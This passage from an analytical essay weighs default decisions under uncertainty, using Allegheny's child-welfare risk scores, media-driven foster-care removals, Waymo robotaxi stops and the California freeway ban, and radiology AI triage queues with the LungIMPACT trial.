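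The Colorado data weaken this objection. Children there with higher scores also had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, which child-protection staff don't control. But a score can predict harm and still overstate the risk for families with long records.

In discussion groups that Stapleton and colleagues held with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and charity staff, people objected to the data and feared racial bias. They wanted families to have more say in how agencies use such tools, and thought the money would do more good if it went directly to families. Screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they didn't know how the tool calculated its scores, and some reran it with altered data to find out. Some felt pressured to follow it, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

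The county replies that nobody had shown the discussion groups the evidence of narrowing racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child protection in general. It adds that the investigators who visit families never see the score, and that screeners made worse decisions without it. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

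That comparison ranks the reports by the tool's own scores, so it shows that the screeners were wrong only if the scores were right. The evidence on race gives good reason to doubt that the tool widened the gap between Black and white families, but it doesn't address the objections of people who wanted a say or would have spent the money differently.

Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an investigation hostile to risk-scoring tools, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports that the federal government offered agencies $6 million in 2026 to try predictive software, including on hotlines.

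### Sixty deaths in the news

Nixzmary Brown, a seven-year-old in Brooklyn, died from a beating in January 2006. New York's child-protection agency had investigated her family and left her at home. The New York Post ran front-page stories about her for nine days in a row. The city removed 3,876 children from their homes that year, up from 1,944 the year before. More than 50 children known to the agency have died every year since 2011, without a similar surge in removals.

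Heath (2023), in *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, tested whether agencies across the country react in this way. A program searched the archives of 108 local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 for stories about children who had died of maltreatment. It picked out months when the number of these stories for a state or large county was at least three standard deviations above that place's average. Heath treated months close together as one episode, which left 60 episodes.

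For each episode, Heath compared removals in the two years before and after, and subtracted the change in places with no recent episode. As in the Kentucky study, the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

After heavy coverage, the rate at which agencies removed children under ten from home for the first time rose by 19% over 24 months. In years without such coverage, it fell by 1.8% on average. The increase was 23% when at least one story appeared in the first five pages of a newspaper, and about 6%, which was not statistically significant, when none did. The increase was also smaller when there were fewer stories.

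Heath concludes that agencies react to scrutiny more than to information. In an average state, about three children die of maltreatment every month, so one more death should give an agency little information about how common the danger is. Luck also affects which deaths get attention. No episode began in a month when a local team was in a national final or the area had a mass shooting or weather emergency.

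Information may still play a part. Reporters are more likely to pursue a death that exposes a serious failure by the agency, and removals rose by 24% when the death was recent and the agency already knew the child. In any case, agencies responded strongly to identified victims in the news, although the donation experiments found little sign that identification by itself makes people more generous. Yelderman, Wood and Summers (2022), in *Media Reports of Child Deaths and the Relationship to Foster Care Entries and Exits*, likewise found that foster-care entries rose one to two months after an increase in news about child deaths.

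Most of the reaction came after the hotline stage. Calls from the public rose by a statistically insignificant 2%, and investigations by about 4%, but removals per investigation rose by 10%. A default on the hotline would do little to limit such a reaction, because it doesn't bind the investigators and judges who decide on removals.

### Was the reaction a panic?

Scrutiny seems to have pushed agencies to remove children in cases that already looked serious, rather than more or less indiscriminately. Heath estimated each investigated child's chance of being the subject of another investigation within six months. Removals rose by about 30% among the tenth of children at highest risk, and didn't detectably change among the four-tenths at lowest risk.

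Some of these removals appear to have protected children. Hospital admissions with injury as the main diagnosis fell by 7% among children on Medicaid, which is more striking because children in foster care qualify for Medicaid automatically, and that would tend to push the number up. Heath calculates about one fewer injury admission for every six extra removals. The average stay in foster care lasts 21 months, so each avoided admission came with about ten years of foster care. That could be worthwhile if the avoided admissions indicate that removals also prevented a great deal of abuse that never reached a hospital, but the avoided admissions alone are a small benefit for so much time in care.

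In the hospital data, injury admissions fell among children on Medicaid but barely changed among all children. Because Heath measured both rates against the whole child population, the fall implies a similar rise among the other children. No such rise was detectable among privately insured children, so random error may explain part of the pattern. The hospital data covered only 15 of the 55 states and counties in the study.

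Deaths from accidents and homicide didn't detectably change. The estimate rules out a fall of more than about 5%, but many of these deaths have nothing to do with maltreatment, so maltreatment deaths could have fallen by perhaps 10% without detectably changing the total.

The annual removal rate rose by 12.7 per 10,000 Black children and 4.0 per 10,000 white children, widening the gap between the two groups by 31%. The percentage increases were similar (17% and 15%) because agencies had already been removing Black children at about twice the rate of white children. But Heath finds larger increases for Black children at most levels of predicted risk, which is hard to explain if agencies were responding only to danger.

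### Foster care and deaths across the states

Campaigners on both sides cited national trends as evidence on whether removing more children prevents deaths. Between 2018 and 2023, the rate of entry into foster care fell by 29% and the rate of reported maltreatment deaths rose by about 10%, which suggests that foster care saves lives. But between 2022 and 2024, as NCCPR's *Latest federal data show significant decline in child abuse fatalities* (2026) points out, entries fell by about 6% and known deaths fell by 12%, which suggests that it doesn't.

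The second pair is also unreliable. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR) campaigns against unnecessary removals. *Child Maltreatment 2024*, from its critics at Child Welfare Monitor, notes that Maryland's reported deaths fell from 83 to 46 in one year after officials realized they had been counting every death they investigated, whether or not maltreatment was the cause.

*Foster Care and Child Maltreatment Mortality Rates in the US* (Edwards, Fong and Apel, 2025) compares death rates within states over time, using 24,108 deaths from 2010 to 2023. After allowing for national changes and lasting differences between states, it found that a state's death rate did not tend to fall in years when its foster-care entries rose. Rutgers University publicized the study in January 2026, and NCCPR (2026) announced that the logic of the child-protection system was "a house of cards"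 that had just collapsed.

This kind of correlation can count against the claim that cuts in foster care have caused a large, obvious rise in deaths, but it can't show what would have happened to the children whom agencies left at home. The estimate is also slightly above zero. Each additional foster care entry per 1,000 children was associated with 0.17 more deaths per 100,000 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34). If the relationship were causal, that would mean 1.7 extra deaths for every 1,000 children placed in foster care, but Edwards and colleagues don't claim that it is.

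Heath's study suggests one way the correlation could mislead. A publicized death leads an agency to remove more children, so deaths can raise foster-care entries even if entries lower deaths. If foster care prevented one death for every 1,000 children placed, the true figure would be −0.1, and an upward bias of 0.27 would be enough to produce the reported result.

The dates in the data make this worse. Marie Cohen explains in *How did peer reviewers let this one get by?* that most states report a death in the year when officials attribute it to maltreatment, which can be as much as seven years after the child died. The study therefore partly compares one year's removals with deaths from earlier years. Cohen also notes that states change what they count. Texas, for example, narrowed its legal definition of neglect in 2021, and its reported deaths fell from 255 in 2020 to 176 in 2022. Edwards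 and colleagues simulated several kinds of reporting error and still found no protective effect, but the critics doubt that these simulations account for the delay in reporting.

A real effect could also be too small to detect. Annual entries fell by about 81,000 between 2019 and 2024. If every 1,000 placements prevented one death, that drop would mean about 80 more deaths a year, which could easily go undetected among roughly 2,000 deaths that states count in different ways. Neither this study nor Heath's gives a good reason to expect that removing more children in general would prevent many deaths, though both leave open whether removing a small number of correctly identified children would.

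### Children whom neither default reaches

Allegheny's low-risk default excludes any household with a child under seven. That is a sensible precaution, because in the states that gave details, 82% of the children who died of maltreatment in 2023 were under six. But these younger children still get an automatic investigation only if somebody in the household has a high enough score. If a toddler lives in a household with a score of 10, the screener decides whether to investigate based on the call.

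So does everyone with a score from 13 to 17. If Allegheny's screeners treat middling scores as Wildeman's caseworkers did, the tool has little influence on these families. Some families may have low or middling scores because the county has few records about them, for example if they have just moved there. About 30% of the children in the Larimer trial had no family history with the agency.

Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier hotline report that nobody investigated. Better screening could have led investigators to some of them sooner. But the figure includes only children whom investigators eventually visited, so it doesn't measure how many maltreated children have never been reported.

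Race may affect who gets reported. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors seemed more likely to report possible abuse in Black children and to overlook it in white children. A fairer decision after the call can't help a white child whose doctor never reports the abuse, or spare a Black family an unfounded report that has already been made.

Allegheny County tries to reach some unreported families through Hello Baby, a voluntary program for parents of newborns that uses a separate risk model to decide which families to offer the most help. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby*, the program doesn't share its scores with child-protection staff or report parents who refuse to take part. Parents would have more reason to avoid the program if it did either. An older child whom nobody has reported gets no score from either model.

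## Robotaxis that stop when unsure, and regulators that stop robotaxis

When a hotline screener can't tell how serious a report is, the case can usually wait while someone makes a few calls, but a driverless taxi has only seconds. Its makers therefore need a default for when the software can't work out what is happening. They usually have the car stop or pull over until remote staff or a roadside crew can help, but a stationary car on a busy road is also a hazard.

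Regulators also need a default for what happens to a whole fleet after some of its cars do something dangerous, since leaving the fleet on the road is as much a decision as removing it.

### Stopping in the wrong place

On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo robotaxi onto the US 101 freeway just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo hadn't cleared the car for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 meters past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to pass and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck had back pain but declined to go to the hospital.

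*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed this crash and 77 others that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Each crash injured someone or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| A vehicle or bicycle hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
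| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 |

Other drivers caused most of these crashes. In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The review found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly have been at fault, when it struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo's other possible mistakes all involved excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place or staying there too long. But a review of serious crashes leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, and such driving later became Waymo's main problem with regulators.

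### Staying put and driving on

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why a company might want its cars to stay put. Another vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Two years later, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo moving at 35 miles per hour. The car braked but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. His foot wasn't broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of what happened with Cruise. If so, the harm to one widely publicized victim changed the default for everyone. The change would be right for most crashes, but not when someone is trapped under a wheel.

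The threshold formula shows why a good default for one road may be a bad one for another. Suppose that stopping prevents a harm of 99 if there is a real danger ahead, and causes a harm of 1 if there isn't. The car should then stop once the chance of danger passes 1%. If a needless stop is 20 times as harmful on a freeway, the threshold rises to about 17%. But driving into a real danger is also worse at freeway speed. If that harm were also 20 times as great, the threshold would return to 1%. Engineers therefore need to estimate both harms for each kind of road to set the threshold.

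Waymo's cars have also driven on when they should not have. On faster roads, they sometimes slowed down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Another NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. In May 2026, a police officer directing traffic waved a Waymo to a stop, but it drove forward into a collision after passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

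### Stops that the statistics miss

Human drivers who are unsure what to do make different choices, but a fleet running the same software may repeat the same one. In April 2024 a Waymo near a US 101 on-ramp in San Francisco pulled into an area that cones had closed off. It couldn't take the only other route, the freeway, because Waymo then drove there only with a human at the wheel. Five more Waymos and several human drivers followed it into the closure, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Clearing the lanes took up to half an hour.

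A power cut can cause the same problem for many cars at once. Waymos shut down during one in San Francisco in December 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes during a mass shooting. Such delays rarely appear in the data companies must give the federal government, which cover crashes, according to a Verge article reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

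Waymo's safety statistics omit even some crashes. They include only those in which a Waymo car made contact with something, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it would exclude the pickup that fell from US 101. If robotaxis cause more crashes of this kind than human drivers do, the published figures won't show it.

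The statistics include crashes in which another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo. Waymo had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. About half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with about one in six for human drivers. The higher share doesn't prove that Waymo's cars brake too readily, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind. But Understanding AI found two rear-end crashes in which the Waymo may have stopped for no good reason.

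### How Waymo lost access to freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. On two days in April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

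Elliot Slade, a passenger in one incident that month, told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs while police were in the distance. He remembered telling his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo."

Waymo suspended freeway rides again and recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human at the wheel. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It finished updating the cars on 29 June. Public rides returned gradually from late July, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

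The fix failed, and Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, as The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Officers had to block it with their cruisers, and a video drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

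Waymo narrowed its operations to keep its cars away from closures. Three days later, on 9 November, three more cars drove into closed lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". None of the closed-lane incidents that autumn had involved a collision or an injury. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its other markets and filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for police hand signals. Each covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal problem, but at the start of December it was still working on the closed-lane problem and hadn't resumed freeway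 rides.

### Does the ban cost lives?

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human at the wheel. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes (82%) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (95%). If the cars are that much safer, banning them seems to leave people with more dangerous human drivers. Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that deploying automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for better ones.

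The serious-injury figures are strong evidence about city streets. Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be luck. But the human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo concedes that it has "limited miles on freeways" without publishing the number. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways* reported at the launch that only some riders had access at first. If Waymo had driven 10 million freeway miles by June, human drivers would probably have had only about one serious crash over the same distance, so even a record of no serious crashes would be weak evidence about Waymo's safety on freeways.

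The advantage may also be smaller on freeways. Nearly two-thirds of the injury crashes Waymo says it avoided were collisions at intersections or with pedestrians or cyclists, all of which are rare on freeways. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles in which intersection crashes also fell the most.

Waymo also keeps changing its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo replies that splitting the data by software version would leave too few miles for each. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's overall crash rate per million miles was falling, but a good average can hide a new fault that affects only a few of those miles.

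Waymo's evidence about deaths is much weaker than its evidence about serious injuries, and the company agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it needs about a billion. About 36,640 people died on American roads last year, or roughly 1.1 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even if Waymo were no safer than average, it would have an 18% chance of one death or none. Over a billion miles, the same rate would result in 11 or 12 deaths, and the chance of five or fewer would be only about 3%. A fleet that halved the risk would then have a fair chance of showing it.

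### What replaces the freeway rides

How much harm the ban does also depends on what passengers do instead. Some will take a Waymo on city streets, and others will drive, call an Uber, take a train or stay at home. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* predicts changes in routes, ride length and cost compared with Uber and Lyft.

In September, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries they would otherwise have suffered. That is true only if human drivers would have driven all the same miles, which Waymo doesn't address. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* objects that robotaxis may add car trips or draw people away from public transit, which is safer. But Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 18% of the human rate. Leaving aside effects on other traffic, its fleet therefore reduces injury crashes if more than about 18% of its miles replace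 human driving.

Streetsblog also cites a 2.6% rise in San Francisco's traffic injuries between 2023 and 2025, but the numbers it gives, 2,896 and 2,907, show a rise of only 0.4%. Too many other things affect a city's total for anyone to infer one fleet's effect from it.

A rough calculation suggests that the ban could cause about two extra serious-injury crashes a year. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. The calculation assumes that 500,000 of those miles were on freeways, that human drivers would take over all of them, and that Waymo would have avoided 95% of the serious crashes those drivers have. On city streets, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Their fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, according to company research that Awan (2026) describes in *Waymo research*. If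 the same ratio holds for serious injuries, the human rate on freeways is about 0.09 per million miles.

These assumptions mostly overstate the harm. Passengers who stay with Waymo and take the slower route would have a serious-crash rate of about 0.01 per million miles, well below the human rate on freeways. But freeways may have made up more of Waymo's driving than the calculation assumes, and a larger fleet would increase the harm proportionally.

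The ban also prevents harm. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days, or about 100 times a year. If 2% of those entries led to a serious crash, that would also mean two such crashes a year, and a car moving at freeway speed could hit several workers at once. Nobody knows the real percentage. The 11 harmless entries don't rule out 2%, because at that rate 11 entries would still have an 80% chance of causing no serious crash.

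So the ban might cause a few serious injuries or prevent a few, and we can't tell which from the data. A ban on city streets would be much harder to defend. Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing a serious-injury crash about every eight days, or some 45 a year, almost certainly most of them on city streets. The DMV let that service continue, using rules adopted in April 2026 that allow it to restrict part of a driverless operation. This is considerably better than having to choose between suspending the whole fleet and doing nothing.

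### Why one car's mistake matters for the whole fleet

When a human driver swerves into a construction zone, the police learn almost nothing about other drivers. But Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one may well be present in all of them. Seven cars entered construction lanes on the same day in May, and three did so on two days in November. These mistakes are not independent, so other cars would probably do the same at a similar closure.

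The DMV also had good reason to doubt that Waymo had the problem under control. The software update in June and the narrower limits in November both failed. The school-bus recall followed a similar pattern. Most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

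Nobody was hurt, but that matters little for this argument. Whether a worker is in the lane when a car drives through is partly luck, and the software has the same fault either way. Waiting for a death would have given the DMV an identified victim but little more information about the fault. By acting earlier, it protected workers who were still statistical victims. The video of the car trying to pass the Highway Patrol may have added to the pressure, but the DMV based its finding of an imminent hazard on repeated entries into construction zones.

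Waymo can use similar reasoning in its own defense. Because its cars share software, a successful repair can reach all of them within weeks, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time. The fleet's good record is also evidence about each car. But that record comes almost entirely from city streets, so it can't offset specific evidence that the cars mishandle closed freeway lanes.

### When to let the cars back

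The DMV says the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV hasn't said publicly how reliable the cars must be, so it could give too much weight to the risk of lifting the ban too early. If it lifted the ban and a robotaxi killed a road worker, the death would be much easier to trace to its decision than an injury in a human-driven car during a needless delay.

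Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers as they expand. He may be right about what the public will accept. But if the DMV required that, it would keep robotaxis off freeways even when they were, say, twice as safe as human drivers there. The passengers hurt in crashes because they rode with human drivers instead would be statistical victims.

A better standard would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes per million freeway miles, and how often those entries cause a crash. People also drive into work zones, sometimes while drunk or looking at a phone, so requiring a rate of zero would be unreasonable. Waymo knows how many freeway miles its cars have driven and could publish the figure. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel who can intervene if a car heads for the cones, so it can measure how often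 the repaired software makes the mistake before anyone relies on it again.

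## Medical scans that software moves to the front of the queue

Like California's freeway ban, software that moves urgent medical scans up a queue helps some people and harms others. A formula gives the size of both effects for the scans, whereas nobody has the data to say whether the freeway ban will injure more people than it protects.

By default, many radiology departments read scans in order of arrival. Triage software checks each new scan for a particular condition, such as a bleed in the brain, and flags suspicious ones so that a radiologist reads them first. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), by Mastrianni, Deshpande and two other scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that the agency has cleared more than 87 of these products. A flagged patient becomes an identified victim. If the software misses an urgent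 case, that patient waits behind every flagged scan, and nobody knows which of the unflagged patients is in danger.

### How long each patient waits

Suppose scans arrive at random, one radiologist takes *s* = 3 minutes on average to read each, and the work keeps the radiologist busy for a share *ρ* = 90% of the time. The software flags a share *f* = 10% of the scans. Reading times vary exponentially, a standard assumption under which most scans are quick and a few take much longer. The formulas that Virtamo derives in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, then give these average waits:

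- First come, first served: *ρs* / (1 − *ρ*) = 2.7 / 0.1 = 27 minutes
- Flagged scans, read first: *ρs* / (1 − *fρ*) = 2.7 / 0.91 = 3.0 minutes
- Unflagged scans: *ρs* / [(1 − *fρ*)(1 − *ρ*)] = 2.7 / 0.091 = 29.7 minutes

The 2.7 minutes is the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one. After that, a flagged scan waits only for flagged scans that arrived earlier. An unflagged scan waits for every scan ahead of it and for any flagged scans that arrive while it waits. If every scan took exactly 3 minutes to read, all three waits would be half as long.

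The flagged tenth of the scans each wait 24 minutes less and the other nine-tenths each wait 2.7 minutes longer, so the average wait over all scans is still 27 minutes. Kleinrock (1965) proved in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines* that if one multiplies each group's average wait by its share of the radiologist's time and adds the results, the total is the same whatever the order of reading, because reordering the queue doesn't change the amount of work in it. When scans in all groups take equally long to read, the average wait therefore can't change.

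*On Kleinrock's Theorem* lists the conditions. The radiologist must never sit idle while a scan is waiting, must finish each scan before starting another, and must not read faster or slower because of the order. Under these conditions, a flag only moves waiting time from one patient to another, whereas software that shortened the reading could reduce everyone's wait. If flagged scans take longer to read than the rest, reading them first raises the average wait.

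Some departments let a flagged scan interrupt the one the radiologist is reading. Under the formulas in *The M/M/1 system with priorities*, flagged scans would then wait about 0.3 minutes and the others about 30 minutes. These estimates leave out any time the radiologist loses returning to the interrupted scan.

### Counting the patients who are ill

The average over all scans is a poor measure of the benefit, because most patients aren't harmed by waiting a few more minutes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show something urgent and the software finds 90% of them. It flags 100 scans, of which 45 are urgent and 55 are false alarms. The 45 patients with urgent flagged scans each wait about 24 minutes less, for a total of 1,081 minutes. The five missed patients each wait 2.7 minutes longer, for a total of 13 minutes. The other 895 unflagged patients, who have nothing urgent, each wait less than three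 minutes longer, for a total of almost 40 hours.

For some conditions, researchers can estimate how much a shorter wait improves patients' health. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) cites trial data on strokes caused by a blocked large artery. For every 15 minutes sooner that treatment came, 3.9% of patients ended up less disabled. If all 50 patients had this kind of stroke, and every minute saved in the queue meant treatment a minute sooner, about three of the 45 would be less disabled. The chance that at least one of the missed five ended up more disabled would be about 3%.

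Putting the identified patients first is clearly right in this example, and it would be even if the software were much worse at finding them. At a sensitivity of 50%, with 100 scans still flagged, 25 patients would gain 601 minutes and the 25 missed patients would lose 67.

The benefit is much smaller when the queue is short. Thompson and colleagues modeled a radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan. Software with typical accuracy saved patients with the target condition about 36 minutes when the radiologist was busy 80% of the time, but only about 2 minutes at 30%. They also report a saving of about an hour for the busier clinic, which can't be right because the average wait there without software would be 40 minutes.

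### False alarms and conditions the software doesn't cover

False alarms also reduce the benefit because they slow the flagged queue a little and the unflagged queue a lot. Only the number of false alarms varies in the table, with the same 50 urgent patients and 90% sensitivity throughout.

| Share of all scans flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if unflagged | Gained by the 45 found | Lost by the 5 missed |
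|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 min | 29.7 min | 1,081 min | 13 min |
| 30% | 3.7 min | 37.0 min | 1,049 min | 50 min |
| 50% | 4.9 min | 49.1 min | 994 min | 110 min |
| 90% | 14.2 min | 142.1 min | 576 min | 576 min |

In the last row, the software flags 90% of urgent scans and 90% of all scans, so it does no better than flagging at random, and the gains and losses cancel out. Urgent patients benefit on average whenever the software flags a larger share of urgent scans than of all scans. This condition is easy to meet, but software that meets it can still leave each missed patient waiting a long time. When the software flags 50% of all scans, a missed patient loses as much time as a flagged one gains.

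Patients with an urgent condition that the software doesn't look for are in the same position as the missed five, but there may be many more of them. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue of brain scans with software for blocked arteries and for subdural bleeds, which lie beneath the brain's outer covering, but none for subarachnoid bleeds, which surround the brain. Each scan took 30 minutes on average. With the radiologist busy 80% of the time, the two-class formulas give waits about 80 minutes shorter for the two covered conditions and about 20 minutes longer for the third. Ranking the flagged scans by urgency barely affected the third group, since most of its scans stayed behind all the flagged ones.

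A simpler simulation tested software only for blocked arteries, at increasing rates of false alarms. Up to a rate of about 20%, patients with subdural bleeds were delayed by less than 15 minutes. Above that, their delay grew to about 50 minutes, and patients with blocked arteries began to lose some of the time they had gained.

Evaluating only the target condition would miss these delays. Mastrianni and colleagues know of no earlier work that measured them, and they haven't confirmed their results in a hospital, because that would require records of every condition in the queue. Their model also has a single radiologist, which makes both the time saved and the delays as large as they are likely to get.

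### Putting a limit on the wait

Even when the average delay is a few minutes, a few scans can be delayed much longer. In a busy period, new flagged scans can keep being placed ahead of an unflagged one for hours. A department can prevent this by moving any scan to the front once it has waited a set time.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) tested a cap in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. They recorded how quickly a Hamburg hospital took and reported 1,408 chest X-rays, then simulated about a million more. The software checked for eight findings and ranked them by urgency, with a collapsed lung first. These were the times from X-ray to report, in minutes:

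| | In order of arrival | Software, no cap | Software with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, average | 80.1 | 35.6 | 38.5 |
| Collapsed lung, longest | 890 | 1,178 | 979 |
| Normal X-ray, average | 80.2 | 113.9 | 114.4 |
| Normal X-ray, longest | 940 | 2,093 | 1,412 |

Without a cap, the software more than halved the average time for a collapsed lung but lengthened the longest time from about 15 hours to almost 20. The cap removed most of that increase and added only three minutes to the average. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that the cap keeps the longest times as short as under first come, first served. That is nearly true for a collapsed lung but not for most other findings. For congestion of the lungs, for example, the longest time was 916 minutes under first come, first served and 1,357 with the cap.

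They also tried making the software more sensitive, so that it missed 5% of collapsed lungs instead of 18%. This didn't help the unluckiest patients. The longest time rose to 1,293 minutes because the more sensitive setting produced many more false alarms, so anyone the software still missed had more scans to wait behind.

The conservation law also applies to a cap. Gupta, Hemachandra and Venkateswaran (2018), in *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues*, analyse a version in which a low-priority job joins the end of the priority queue after a set time. They show that rules of this type can produce any split of the average waits, from strict priority for one group to strict priority for the other, but the weighted total never changes. In the example with 10% of scans flagged, each minute taken off the average unflagged wait adds nine minutes to the average flagged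 wait. A cap is therefore an inefficient way to help unflagged patients in general, and works best when it is long enough to affect only the extreme cases. If it is too short, many unflagged scans will reach it on a busy day, and flagged scans will lose their advantage when they need it most.

### Faster reports in real hospitals

Hospital data support the prediction that flags matter most when the queue is long. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied chest scans for blood clots in the lungs at a hospital in Chicago. After the hospital introduced the software, the average time to a report for patients who had clots fell from 69 to 47 minutes during working hours. At night and on weekends, when scans arrived more slowly, it fell by only 3 minutes, which was not statistically significant. A queueing model based on the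 hospital's workload had predicted savings of 30 and 2 minutes.

The match with the model is encouraging, but the study compared two periods without randomisation. The researchers also had to discard about a third of the scans because the recorded times showed the report finished before the scan. They measured waits only for patients with clots, so they don't report how much longer anyone else waited.

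Earlier studies of the same condition had mixed results. One found a significant saving of 12 minutes, and two found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could have been due to chance. For clots found on scans done for other reasons, one hospital's median time to a report fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours, while another study found no significant change. In stroke care, where a team may be waiting to operate, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a group of patients whose treatment began 23 minutes sooner with the software.

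### The LungIMPACT trial

A faster report helps only if it makes later steps in care happen sooner, and the largest randomised trial of scan prioritisation found no sign that it did. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, LungIMPACT, in which software checked 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff at five English NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted radiologists to abnormal X-rays so that they could read those first.

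| Median time from X-ray to | Without priority | With priority |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ between the groups. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, but among those done within 14 days of it, the median wait was 8 days in both groups.

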